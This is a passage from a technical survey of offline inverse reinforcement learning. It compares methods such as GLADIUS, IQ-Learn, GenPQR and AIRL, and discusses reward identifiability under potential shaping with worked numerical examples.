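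The upper level is supposed to choose the reward that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. But Park holds the Q-function fixed during this step, so the gradient of the likelihood with respect to the reward is zero. Park therefore replaces the step with a regression that sets the reward to Q(s, a) − γV(s′), which is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward.

Park claims that alternating the two steps converges to a unique reward. The argument uses two Lipschitz constants, one limiting how much the Q-function changes when the reward changes, and the other limiting how much the reward changes when the Q-function does. If their product is below 1, each round brings any two candidate rewards closer together, so only one can be a fixed point. Park assumes that the product is below 1 but does not derive it. Lipschitz continuity guarantees only that the constants are finite.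 For example, doubling a number is Lipschitz continuous, but it moves numbers apart.

The assumption fails in the simplest case, α = 0. The lower level computes the Q-function for the current reward, and the upper level converts it back into the same reward. So every reward is a fixed point, and the distance between two candidate rewards never shrinks.

With α above zero, the algorithm does learn from the data. If all quantities are stored in tables and each lower-level problem is solved exactly, one round changes the reward by

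r_new(s, a) = r_old(s, a) + α [1 − π(a | s)/d(a | s)],

where d(a | s) is the share of action a among the recorded actions in state s, and π is the soft-optimal policy for the new reward. The reward stops changing when π equals d, which is true of many different rewards. In each state, the average reward over the recorded actions also never changes, so the starting reward determines which answer the algorithm reaches. The table shows this for the wait-or-go example, with data from the demonstrator who goes with probability 0.8.

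| Starting reward for going | Starting reward for waiting | Final reward for going | Final reward for waiting | Probability of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.39 | −1.55 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.14 | −0.57 | 0.8 |

Both answers fit the recordings perfectly, but they lead to different predictions about new choices. If the agent could also end the episode for a reward of 5, it would prefer this new exit to the old one by 100 to 1 under the first answer, but prefer the old one by about 170 to 1 under the second. Fixing the reward for waiting at 0 would give the single answer 15.87, but the answer would be unique only because of that restriction.

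The method has two further problems. The penalty applies to every action in the dataset, so if the data include other people's transitions, the Q-function learns to predict their actions too. Park also argues that at the best reward the demonstrator's action has probability 1, which contradicts the paper's assumption that the demonstrator is soft-optimal.

In Park's experiments with one demonstrated trajectory, BiCQL-ML beat behaviour cloning, ValueDICE and an adversarial method on three of four MuJoCo robots. ValueDICE did slightly better on the fourth, Half-Cheetah. Park reports these results only as graphs and does not include Offline ML-IRL or CLARE in the comparison. To score each reward, Park used it to train a new policy in the simulator, so the policy for BiCQL-ML had training in the simulator that the cloned policy did not.

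### When the data cover only the demonstrator

The hardest case is a dataset that contains only demonstrations. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) points out that reward estimates can then be inaccurate wherever the demonstrator's occupancy is small. Methods that do not plan in a model have the same limitation. For example, the error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) includes an explicit coverage constant and multiplies the error in the estimated policy by 1/(1 − γ).

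One response is to weaken the definition of a feasible reward. The older definition requires the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, including states it never reaches. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) drops the requirement for unreached states, because no demonstration could show whether it holds there and a policy trained for the same task does not need it.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) goes further by giving each reward function two scores, one for the best case and one for the worst case that the limited data allow. The worst-case score shows a weakness of using demonstrations alone. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in each state, the data contain no information about where the other actions lead. The only reward functions certain to explain the behaviour are those that give the demonstrator's action the highest immediate reward. This rules out any explanation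 in which the demonstrator accepts less now to gain more later, such as a driver who takes a slow side road to reach a motorway. Recordings of other drivers, even poor ones, help because they show where the other actions lead.

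## Methods that avoid the repeated policy optimisation

If the reward may be any function of state and action, maximum likelihood needs no policy optimisation at all. Set the reward to the log of the demonstrator's own policy:

r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s).

With the reward r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), where π_E is the expert's policy, the soft value of every state is zero. Setting V = 0 in the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), and the log-sum-exp of these Q-values over actions is log 1 = 0, because the action probabilities sum to one. The soft-optimal policy is therefore π_E itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that no reward achieves a higher likelihood. Behaviour cloning, which estimates the action probabilities directly, therefore solves the whole maximum-likelihood problem without transition probabilities or a discount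 factor.

For the wait-or-go demonstrator who goes with probability 0.8, this reward is −0.22 for going and −1.61 for waiting. In earlier sections, where the reward for waiting was fixed at 0, the reward for going was 15.87. Both rewards fit the recordings perfectly because they differ only by potential shaping.

The same paper proves that the log-policy, used as a reward, gives the correct difference in expected reward between any two policies, provided the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. For example, always going beats the demonstrator's policy by 0.39 under either reward. But the log-policy cannot predict how the demonstrator would respond to new transition probabilities. If waiting began to end the episode one time in ten, an agent with the reward of 15.87 would go 95 per cent of the time, while the log-policy would still predict 80 per cent. Its prediction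 stays the same after any such change because V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation whatever the transition probabilities are.

Predicting these responses requires some prior knowledge of the reward. Several of the methods below assume that the analyst knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every state.

### Hotz and Miller's inversion

In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller showed that choice probabilities reveal differences in value. In the soft-optimal model, the relation is

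log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

Suppose b is the anchor action and its known reward is g(s). Since V(s) = Q(s, b) − log π(b | s),

V(s) = g(s) − log π(b | s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, b].

This equation is linear in V, so the analyst solves it once rather than after every reward update. The reward of any other action is then V(s) + log π(a | s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a]. The earlier hand solution of the wait-or-go example used this same inversion, with waiting as the anchor.

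The inputs are the estimated action probabilities, the estimated transition probabilities, the discount factor and the anchor's reward. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, describe the original method as using simulation to estimate future values, but add that some problems need none. Their version of Rust's bus problem is one of these. Keeping an engine at mileage x costs x, replacing it costs 5, and replacement resets the mileage to 1. Replacement leads to the same state from everywhere, so its Q-value is the same at every mileage and cancels. If p(x) is the probability of replacing at mileage x, and x′ is the mileage after keeping the engine for another period, then

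r(x, keep) − r(x, replace) = log[(1 − p(x))/p(x)] + γ E[log p(x′)] − γ log p(1).

At mileage 1, the manager replaces the engine 9.3 per cent of the time. The three terms, 2.28, −0.54 and 2.26, add up to 4.00, the correct difference between −1 and −5. The calculation looks only one period ahead.

However, the method takes logarithms of estimated probabilities, and these estimates are unreliable for rare actions. In one sample of about 20,000 simulated decisions, the manager replaced the engine all 73 times it reached mileage 9. The true probability of keeping the engine at that mileage is 0.2 per cent, but the recorded share is zero, and its logarithm is infinite. The analyst has to smooth the probabilities, which introduces some bias. Like world-model methods, the inversion works poorly when states have many dimensions.

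### IQ-Learn

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a single soft Q-function on the demonstrator's transitions. Any Q-function implies soft values V(s) and a reward, Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a]. IQ-Learn maximises the demonstrator's discounted total of this reward, minus both the average soft value of the starting state and a penalty on large rewards. It returns a policy and a reward without an inner planning loop.

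Without its penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn would be behaviour cloning, because the soft values cancel along the demonstrator's trajectories and leave only the discounted log-likelihood of the actions. The penalty selects one of the many rewards that fit equally well, but it also moves the fitted policy away from the data. In the wait-or-go example, a penalty of a quarter of the squared reward gives fitted rewards of 0.03 for going and −1.20 for waiting, and the fitted policy goes 71 per cent of the time instead of 80.

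IQ-Learn's penalty determines the reward computed from its Q-function, and this is a problem because that reward need not agree with what the analyst knows about the demonstrator. Kang and colleagues object instead that the Q-function may not satisfy the Bellman equation, which would make it invalid to compute a reward from it. This objection is not strictly correct, because every Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the reward it implies.

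### Why squared one-step errors are biased

Kang and colleagues' method, GLADIUS, also trains a Q-function directly, but uses the anchor's reward. Its loss has two parts. The negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions determines the differences between Q-values within each state. The squared error in the soft Bellman equation for the anchor action determines the overall level of those Q-values.

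The second part is hard to estimate because the recordings usually contain only one next state for each state and action. The one-step error, r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a), is correct on average, but its square is not:

E[(r + γV(s′) − Q)²] = (r + γE[V(s′)] − Q)² + γ² Var[V(s′)].

The analyst wants to minimise only the first term on the right. The variance term favours Q-functions that give similar values to all possible next states, and more data does not remove this term. Sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, because the product of their errors averages to the square of the mean error. This is why the difficulty is called the double-sampling problem.

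The bias can be large. Suppose 5 per cent of waits end the episode and the demonstrator goes with probability 0.8. With waiting as the anchor, the correct reward for going is 10.88, but minimising the uncorrected squared error gives 3.70, even with unlimited data.

GLADIUS corrects this with a second function, ζ(s, a), which it trains by regression to predict V(s′). The average squared error of that prediction estimates the variance, and GLADIUS subtracts γ² times this estimate from the loss. In the example, this restores the answer of 10.88. Training alternates between improving ζ and improving Q. After training, the reward is Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a). GLADIUS never estimates transition probabilities or simulates a policy.

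### How well GLADIUS recovers rewards

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on the bus problem. They gave Rust's algorithm and ML-IRL the exact transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. SAmQ, another method in the comparison, groups similar states to reduce the computation needed for planning. The table shows the average percentage error in the reward, weighted by how often the manager makes each decision. Each trajectory has 100 decisions.

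| Trajectories | Rust | ML-IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | – | 119 | 46 |

GLADIUS's lead over Rust's algorithm and ML-IRL is partly due to the anchor. Its estimated reward for replacement stays within 0.3 per cent of −5 at every mileage, even where the data contain only one replacement, which suggests that replacement was the anchor. If so, GLADIUS was given the reward for the 43 per cent of decisions that were replacements, while the other two methods had to estimate it. The anchor also gives GLADIUS an advantage over IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning, whose objectives do not use this information. Because replacement always leads to mileage 1, the variance term would be zero, so the test would provide little evidence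 about the correction to the loss.

A harder version added up to 100 irrelevant state variables, which would make a table of states impossible. With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2 per cent with two extra variables to 11.4 per cent with 100. SAmQ's error was 1.8 per cent with two extra variables and 2.8 per cent with five, where GLADIUS's was 2.5 per cent. SAmQ has no results for more than five.

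Kang and colleagues also prove that GLADIUS converges to the correct Q-function. Their proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least proportional to the gap between the loss and its minimum, so gradient descent cannot stop at a poor solution. The error in Q is the sum of a term proportional to 1/√N for N transitions and an optimisation error of order T^(−1/4) after T steps. The theorem assumes that the chosen class of functions contains the true Q-function. Kang and colleagues also assume i.i.d. transitions, but the bus data violate this assumption because they come from long trajectories.

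Another, more troublesome condition is that both networks must be able to adjust their outputs independently at every recorded point they evaluate. With 100 extra variables, the Q-network had only about 1,150 weights for some 80,000 training states, so it could not meet this condition. If each state appears only once, a ζ network that did meet it could reproduce every recorded V(s′) exactly. With no prediction error left to subtract, the bias would return, so the correction works only if ζ averages over similar states.

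Kang and colleagues expected behaviour cloning to beat GLADIUS at pure imitation, which does not require a reward, but their results were mixed. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, cloning reached 107.4 per cent of the demonstrator's score with 15 demonstrations, compared with 106.1 per cent for GLADIUS. With one demonstration, GLADIUS reached 107.3 per cent and cloning 103.4 per cent.

### One classification and a series of regressions

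*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* avoids squared Bellman errors by separating the two tasks that GLADIUS combines. Its method, GenPQR, first trains a classifier to estimate log π_E(a | s). It then fixes the reward's average under a chosen reference policy μ at a known value g(s) in each state. An anchor action is the special case in which μ always takes that action. The method solves

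Q(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ_b μ(b | s′) Q(s′, b)]

and returns the reward Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s). This Q is the value of following μ when the reward is log π_E − g, so it differs from the demonstrator's soft Q-value.

The equation is linear, and repeated regression can solve it. Each round computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition using the previous round's Q, then fits a new Q to those values. A regression estimates an average, so one next state per action is enough, and the double-sampling problem does not arise.

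The estimated reward depends on the number of rounds. In the wait-or-go example, starting from zero with waiting as the anchor, eight rounds give a reward of 8.94 for going, and 44 rounds are needed to come within 1 per cent of 15.87. The paper's neural-network experiments used eight rounds at the same discount factor, 0.9, but their error may be smaller, because most of the missing value cancels when all actions lead to similar states.

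The paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and colleagues that learns values only from the anchor action's transitions. The simulated task has five continuous state variables, five actions and deterministic transitions, and each trajectory has ten steps. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward.

| Trajectories | Share of decisions using the anchor | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
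|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is largest when there is little data on the anchor. With 40 actions and 2,500 trajectories, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

In a separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories, the error was 0.37 for GenPQR with a cloned policy, 1.17 for a method labelled MaxEnt-IRL, and 3.40 for the log-policy used directly as the reward. The MaxEnt-IRL result is weak evidence about the nested method, because the version tested used its learned Q-function as the reward without removing the value of future states.

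The reference policy can also come from a second dataset. One 20-action test added 5,000 trajectories that recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions. Replacing an anchor with the average reward in each state, estimated from these trajectories, cut GenPQR's error from 0.443 to 0.210.

The main error bound assumes that μ takes only actions that are reasonably common in the data, and that every action has at least some minimum probability. The error from the classifier can grow as one over the square root of that minimum, so the method works poorly when the demonstrator is nearly deterministic. The analysis assumes independent transitions, although according to the paper, similar regression bounds hold for weakly dependent ones.

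### Confidence intervals

Flexible classifiers and regressions smooth their estimates, and the resulting bias can make ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, correct this bias for quantities such as the expected reward of a policy π. For the log-policy reward, their estimate is the average of V(s₀) over the recorded starting states, plus the average over all recorded transitions of

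w(s) { ρ [log π_E(a | s) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)] + ρ − 1 }.

Here ρ = π(a | s)/π_E(a | s), and w(s) is the discounted time that π spends in state s relative to how often s appears in the data. Q and V are the values of following π, without entropy bonuses. The term in square brackets corrects errors in the estimated Q-function. The term ρ − 1 corrects errors in the estimated log-policy, and is needed only because the reward is unobserved. The remaining error depends on squares and products of the estimation errors, so the separate estimates can converge fairly slowly without invalidating the interval.

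The theory assumes that the discount factor is known and that trajectories, rather than individual transitions, are independent. It also assumes that every action can lead to every state in a single step, with at least some minimum probability density. Taken literally, this last assumption excludes the bus problem, where mileage cannot fall without a replacement.

In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy and from 0.064 to 0.009 for a soft-optimal agent with fewer available actions. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 97.0 per cent of runs for the fixed policy and 94.3 per cent for the soft-optimal agent, but with 2,500 trajectories coverage for the soft-optimal agent was only 90.0 per cent.

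van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed 731 illness episodes from a 1987 American survey, in which employed people chose each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimated the effect of ruling out doctor's visits for the first three days. At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of visits fell by 0.225 per episode, with an interval from 0.198 to 0.251. Expected reward rose by 0.383, with an interval from 0.310 to 0.455.

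The rise in expected reward leaves out the entropy bonus or private shocks, as does the gain to the wait-or-go agent who is made to go at once. With those included, losing an option can never make the agent better off, so the rise does not mean that patients would benefit from the restriction.

The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the discount factor. When the anchor is working without seeing a doctor, the estimated reward for staying home without seeing a doctor on the first day of illness is 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and 0.86 at γ = 0.99. The second estimate lies well outside the first estimate's interval of −0.08 to 0.43.

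### When the nested problem is worth solving

The case for solving the nested problem is strongest when the analyst restricts the reward's form, for example because they believe maintenance costs are proportional to mileage. The log-policy will usually not have that form, so behaviour cloning no longer solves the maximum-likelihood problem. The restriction can also replace the anchor. In the bus problem, the linear form lets Rust's algorithm estimate the replacement cost, which GLADIUS apparently had to know in advance.

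A correct restriction also helps to estimate the reward in situations that the data barely cover. At mileage 10, where the manager almost never keeps the engine, the true reward for keeping it is −10. With 50 trajectories, Rust's algorithm estimated −9.65 and ML-IRL −9.59, while GLADIUS estimated −13.68. Even with 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS was off by 0.64, compared with 0.12 and 0.13 for the other two. GLADIUS's lower average error in the earlier table comes from the low mileages that make up most of the data. But predicting what the manager would do if replacement became much more expensive requires the rewards at high mileages.

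An analyst could instead recover an unrestricted reward and then find the linear function closest to it. van der Laan and colleagues provide confidence intervals for the coefficients of such a fit. This takes less computation, but it still needs an anchor or another normalisation. If the true reward is not linear, the result differs from that of maximum likelihood, which chooses the linear reward that best predicts the actions rather than the one closest to the recovered reward.

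The extra computation in the nested approach matters little when the problem is small, as with Rust's 90 mileage bands. For robots, the nested approach has a further advantage if a simulator is available, because the policy can be trained in states that the demonstrations do not cover. With many state variables, no simulator and no credible restriction on the reward, the regression methods are better, provided the analyst can defend the normalisation.

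## Why behaviour does not determine the reward

The regression methods need a normalisation because different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called a potential, and replace the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a].

This change, called potential shaping, adds the potential of the current state to the reward and subtracts the discounted potential of the next state. When the discounted rewards are summed along a trajectory, these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same.

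In the wait-or-go example, Φ is a single number, and the end of the episode has potential 0. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 15.87 for going and 0 for waiting fits a demonstrator who goes with probability 0.8. Shaping with Φ = −15.87 changes the rewards to 0 for going and −15.87 + 0.9 × 15.87 = −1.587 for waiting. The soft value falls from 16.09 to 0.22, but the agent still goes with probability exp(0 − 0.22) = 0.8.

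### The identification theorem

For fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, two bounded rewards have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for discrete choice models in 2002. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved it for entropy-regularised problems.

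Both directions have short proofs. Suppose first that r₁ and r₂ have the same soft-optimal policy π. For any reward, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which rearranges to

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a].

If we write this equation for r₁ and r₂ and subtract the second from the first, log π cancels. Then r₁ − r₂ is a potential shaping term with Φ = V₁ − V₂.

For the converse, suppose that r₁ is r₂ shaped by Φ, and let Q₂ and V₂ be the soft values for r₂. Adding Φ(s) to Q₂(s, a) for every action raises the soft value of s by Φ(s). Substituting these new values into the soft Bellman equation for r₁ gives

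r₁(s, a) + γ E[V₂(s′) + Φ(s′) | s, a] = Q₂(s, a) + Φ(s),

because the two terms in E[Φ(s′)] cancel. So Q₂ + Φ solves the equation for r₁, and the solution is unique. Adding the same number to the Q-value of every action in a state does not change the choice probabilities, so the policies are equal.

Cao and colleagues state the theorem slightly differently. For any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes that policy soft-optimal with v as its soft value. They also explain the size of the ambiguity by counting. A reward has |S||A| entries, but a policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one, which leaves one number per state undetermined.

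An ordinary optimal agent's behaviour leaves far more about the reward undetermined than a soft-optimal agent's does. If waiting earns 0, an ordinary optimal agent goes immediately whenever θ is positive, so its behaviour reveals only the sign of θ. A soft-optimal agent sometimes makes mistakes, and these show how much it prefers one action to another.

### The same fit and different predictions

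Now change the environment so that waiting also ends the episode. There is no future to consider, so the log-odds of going equal the reward for going minus the reward for waiting. With rewards of 15.87 and 0, the agent waits about once in eight million decisions. With rewards of 0 and −1.587, it goes 83 per cent of the time. Other potentials give other predictions:

| Extra condition on the reward | Going | Waiting | Goes in the original environment | Goes when waiting also ends the episode |
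|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting earns 0 | 15.87 | 0 | 80% | 99.99999% |
| The two rewards add up to 0 | 1.44 | −1.44 | 80% | 95% |
| Going earns 0 | 0 | −1.59 | 80% | 83% |
| The reward is the log-policy | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% | 80% |
| Both actions earn the same | −1.76 | −1.76 | 80% | 50% |

These rewards describe agents with different aims. One values the act of going, and another dislikes waiting. The agent in the last row dislikes each step before the end and does not care how the episode ends, so it has no preference between the two actions once both end the episode. For every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reward fits the original recordings perfectly and predicts that probability.

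All five rewards give any dataset from the original environment the same likelihood, however large the dataset, because the likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy. If the fit is perfect, the analyst has found the right set of rewards, but the correct prediction for a new environment depends on which reward in the set is the true one.

A short calculation shows where the error comes from. Suppose the analyst recovers r shaped by Φ under the old transition probabilities P, and uses it in an environment with probabilities P′. Shaping by Φ under P′ would be harmless. The recovered reward differs from that harmless version by

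γ (E_P′[Φ(s′) | s, a] − E_P[Φ(s′) | s, a]),

which acts as a false bonus for every action whose results have changed. In the example with Φ = −15.87, waiting used to lead back to a state with potential −15.87 and now leads to the end, with potential 0. The false bonus for waiting is 0.9 × 15.87 = 14.28, which cuts the advantage of going from 15.87 to 1.59.

The formula also shows that if the transition probabilities stay the same, there is no false bonus, so every reward that fits the original behaviour gives the same prediction. This is why van der Laan and colleagues can predict how an agent would behave after losing some of its options.

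### Knowing the reward of one action in every state

Magnac and Thesmar solved this problem with the anchor action that the previous section used to compute rewards. By the theorem, if two rewards that fit the behaviour agree on the anchor action, the potential Φ that separates them must satisfy Φ(s) = γ E[Φ(s′) | s, anchor] in every state. The largest absolute value of Φ is then at most γ times itself, so Φ is zero everywhere and the two rewards are the same.

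Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it does not limit which policies the model can fit. For the same reason, the data cannot show that the anchor is wrong. An analyst who sets waiting to 0 gets the first row of the table, and one who sets going to 0 gets the third. The choice of anchor is a substantive claim about the demonstrator when the reward is used to make predictions in a new environment. That claim is most credible when the anchored action is an outside option, such as not buying anything, for which an immediate reward of zero is natural.

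An error in the anchor also causes a larger error in the recovered reward. If waiting is really worth 0.1 instead of 0, the correct reward for going is 16.87, not 15.87. In general, the potential can be wrong by up to the largest anchor error divided by 1 − γ.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The ambiguity also shrinks if the reward depends on the state but not the action. Two such rewards can share a soft-optimal policy only if Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a] is the same for every action, so all actions in a state must lead to the same expected potential. The reward is unique up to an added constant exactly when only constant potentials have this property.

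The wait-or-go example meets the condition because waiting and going lead to different places. The answer is the last row of the table, with the end of the episode fixed at 0. The constant is harmless as long as it applies everywhere, including the end state when episodes can end. If it is left out of the end state, it changes the agent's incentive to finish.

For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues turn the condition into a simple check. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them from the same state in one step. The reward is identifiable if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The same check works for random transitions if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcomes as it has possible next states.

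The condition fails if the state includes something the agent cannot influence. Suppose day and night alternate whatever a worker does. At γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward by day and subtracting 1 by night leaves the worker's behaviour unchanged, because each day's gain exactly cancels the following night's discounted loss.

Unlike an anchor, this restriction can conflict with the data. If a second exit led to the same end state, an agent with a state-only reward would use both exits equally often. With only two actions, though, a state-only reward fits the wait-or-go data perfectly even when the demonstrator values the act of going. It then predicts that the demonstrator will go half the time in the new environment, when the demonstrator would in fact go almost every time.

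### What AIRL recovers

AIRL, one of the adversarial methods in the earlier robot comparisons, tries to separate the reward from the potential during training. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each transition the score

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to learn the reward and h the potential. The classifier estimates the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator as exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), where π is the learner's current policy. Once the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the best classifier answers one half every time, so f must equal the log-probability of the demonstrator's action.

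If the true reward r depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic, that log-probability is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f. Fu and colleagues claim that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, and that h equals the soft value plus a constant.

To see when this holds, let Δ = h − V and δ = g − r. Setting the two expressions equal gives δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0 for every possible transition. If s can lead to both x and y, then Δ(x) = Δ(y). When such links connect all the states, Δ equals a constant c, so δ = (1 − γ)c in every state.

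Kang lists four conditions for the claim and shows what happens without each one:

- The true reward and g depend only on the state. If g may depend on the action, it can absorb any potential, and the full ambiguity returns.
- Transitions are deterministic. Otherwise f varies with the next state that happens to occur, while the log-probability of the action does not, so the two may never be equal. Even if they agree on average, the reward is unique only if the actions' outcomes vary enough to rule out every non-constant potential.
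- The links connect all the states, and every state is reachable in one step from some state. If the states fall into separate groups, each group can have its own constant.
- Training reaches the exact equilibrium. Before that point, f partly reflects the learner's current policy.

Robot training meets the last condition approximately at best. Fu and colleagues tested the state-only restriction separately, using maximum-entropy IRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. They report that IRL with this restriction can recover the true reward exactly in such small problems. They also state, conversely, that a reward valid under all transition probabilities must depend only on the state. This is true only if the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state, since a true reward that depends on actions is also valid under all transition probabilities.

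Cao and colleagues point out that the condition Fu and colleagues place on the transitions leaves the role of actions unclear. If each state has only one action, the states may be linked in the required way, but the demonstrator has no choices that could reveal the reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes instead that the transition matrix minus the identity should have rank |S| − 1. That is not enough by itself either, because a cycle of states with one action each satisfies it.

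### Several environments, discount factors or deadlines

Demonstrations from a second environment can identify the reward without assumptions about its form, provided the reward is the same in both environments. In the wait-or-go example, suppose the demonstrator is also observed in an environment where waiting also ends the episode. The demonstrator's behaviour there identifies one row of the table. If the demonstrator goes 95 per cent of the time, the rewards are 1.44 and −1.44.

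In general, each environment's policy expresses the reward in terms of that environment's unknown soft values. Setting the two expressions equal gives linear equations for the values:

log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′) | s, a] = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′) | s, a].

According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), behaviour in two environments fails to determine a unique reward when one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way. Cao and colleagues proved that if only constant potentials can do this, the reward is unique up to a constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed how to check this by calculating the rank of a matrix. The matrix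 of the equations has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value, and the reward is identifiable if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. All 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments, with 18 states and 5 actions, met this condition.

Two demonstrators in the same environment can be enough to identify the reward if they discount the future differently. At γ = 0.5, a demonstrator with rewards of 15.87 and 0 would go 99.96 per cent of the time, and one with rewards of 0 and −1.587 would go 82 per cent of the time. Rolland and colleagues show that this approach works under the same condition on the transitions that makes a state-only reward identifiable. However, the analyst has to know both discount factors and be sure that both demonstrators have the same reward.

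A deadline can serve the same purpose with a single demonstrator. If the episode ends after a fixed number of steps, waiting at the last step also ends it, so the choice at that step reveals the difference between the two rewards. The choice one step earlier then reveals their level. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which behaviour before a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant. The analyst must know what reward the agent receives at the deadline, the reward must not change over time, and there must be enough recordings to estimate a separate policy for each number of remaining steps.

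Observing an agent in more environments does not help determine its reward for variables it cannot influence. In every climate, a person who enjoys sunshine but cannot change the weather acts the same as one who is indifferent to it. Rolland and colleagues prove that such a variable always leaves part of the reward undetermined. Often this does not matter, because the undetermined part does not affect behaviour in a new environment either. They give a second rank test for the weaker requirement that every reward fitting the observed environments also gives the right policy in a particular new one.

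They applied it to a grid world with 400 states in which wind pushes the agent around. Demonstrations under four wind distributions did not identify the reward, and adding more demonstrators did not help. The recovered reward still gave the right policy under a wind distribution that no demonstrator had faced. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with 400 states, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Data from two levels of productivity volatility were still enough to predict the firm's behaviour at a third, much higher level. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features made it fully identifiable.

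### How different the environments have to be

The rank conditions assume that the analyst knows each policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that with finite data, a pair of environments can pass the rank test and still give a badly wrong reward. Its example has two states, and the demonstrator earns 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Actions have no effect in the first environment, but in the second, one action in state 0 changes the next state's probabilities by a small amount β. The pair passes the rank test for every positive β.

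The demonstrator acts almost at random in both environments, because its actions hardly matter. A reward with the opposite sign, −1 in state 1, therefore fits almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to leave state 0 and state 1 is permanent, an agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step. An agent with the recovered reward leaves with probability 0.04. It loses 4.81 of a possible 16.2 in discounted reward and entropy. (The transition formula printed in the paper describes a different third environment, where the loss would be 1.14. The published figure of 4.81 matches the one described here.)

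Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measurement. In each environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged form a subspace. The rank test checks whether the two environments' subspaces share anything besides constants, while the principal angles between the subspaces measure how close they are to overlapping. If an angle is small, some change to the reward barely affects behaviour in either environment, and ruling it out takes a very accurate fit. They prove that if the two environments differ enough and the fit is good enough, a policy optimised for the recovered reward comes within a chosen amount ε of the best possible true reward, under any transition probabilities.

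They also prove a guarantee for a single demonstrator, but it holds only for small changes in the transitions. This agrees with the formula for the false bonus, which is at most γ times the range of Φ times the total variation distance between the old and new transition probabilities.

However, a large change is not always the most informative one. Suppose the true rewards are 15.87 and 0, and the analyst already knows that the demonstrator goes 80 per cent of the time in the original environment. If waiting always ended the episode, a thousand episodes would almost certainly contain no waits. The analyst could conclude only that waiting probably happens less than 0.3 per cent of the time, so the reward for going could be anything above about 4.7. If waiting instead ended the episode one time in ten, the demonstrator would wait about 5 per cent of the time, and the analyst could use a thousand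 episodes to estimate the reward for going with a standard error of about 1.5.

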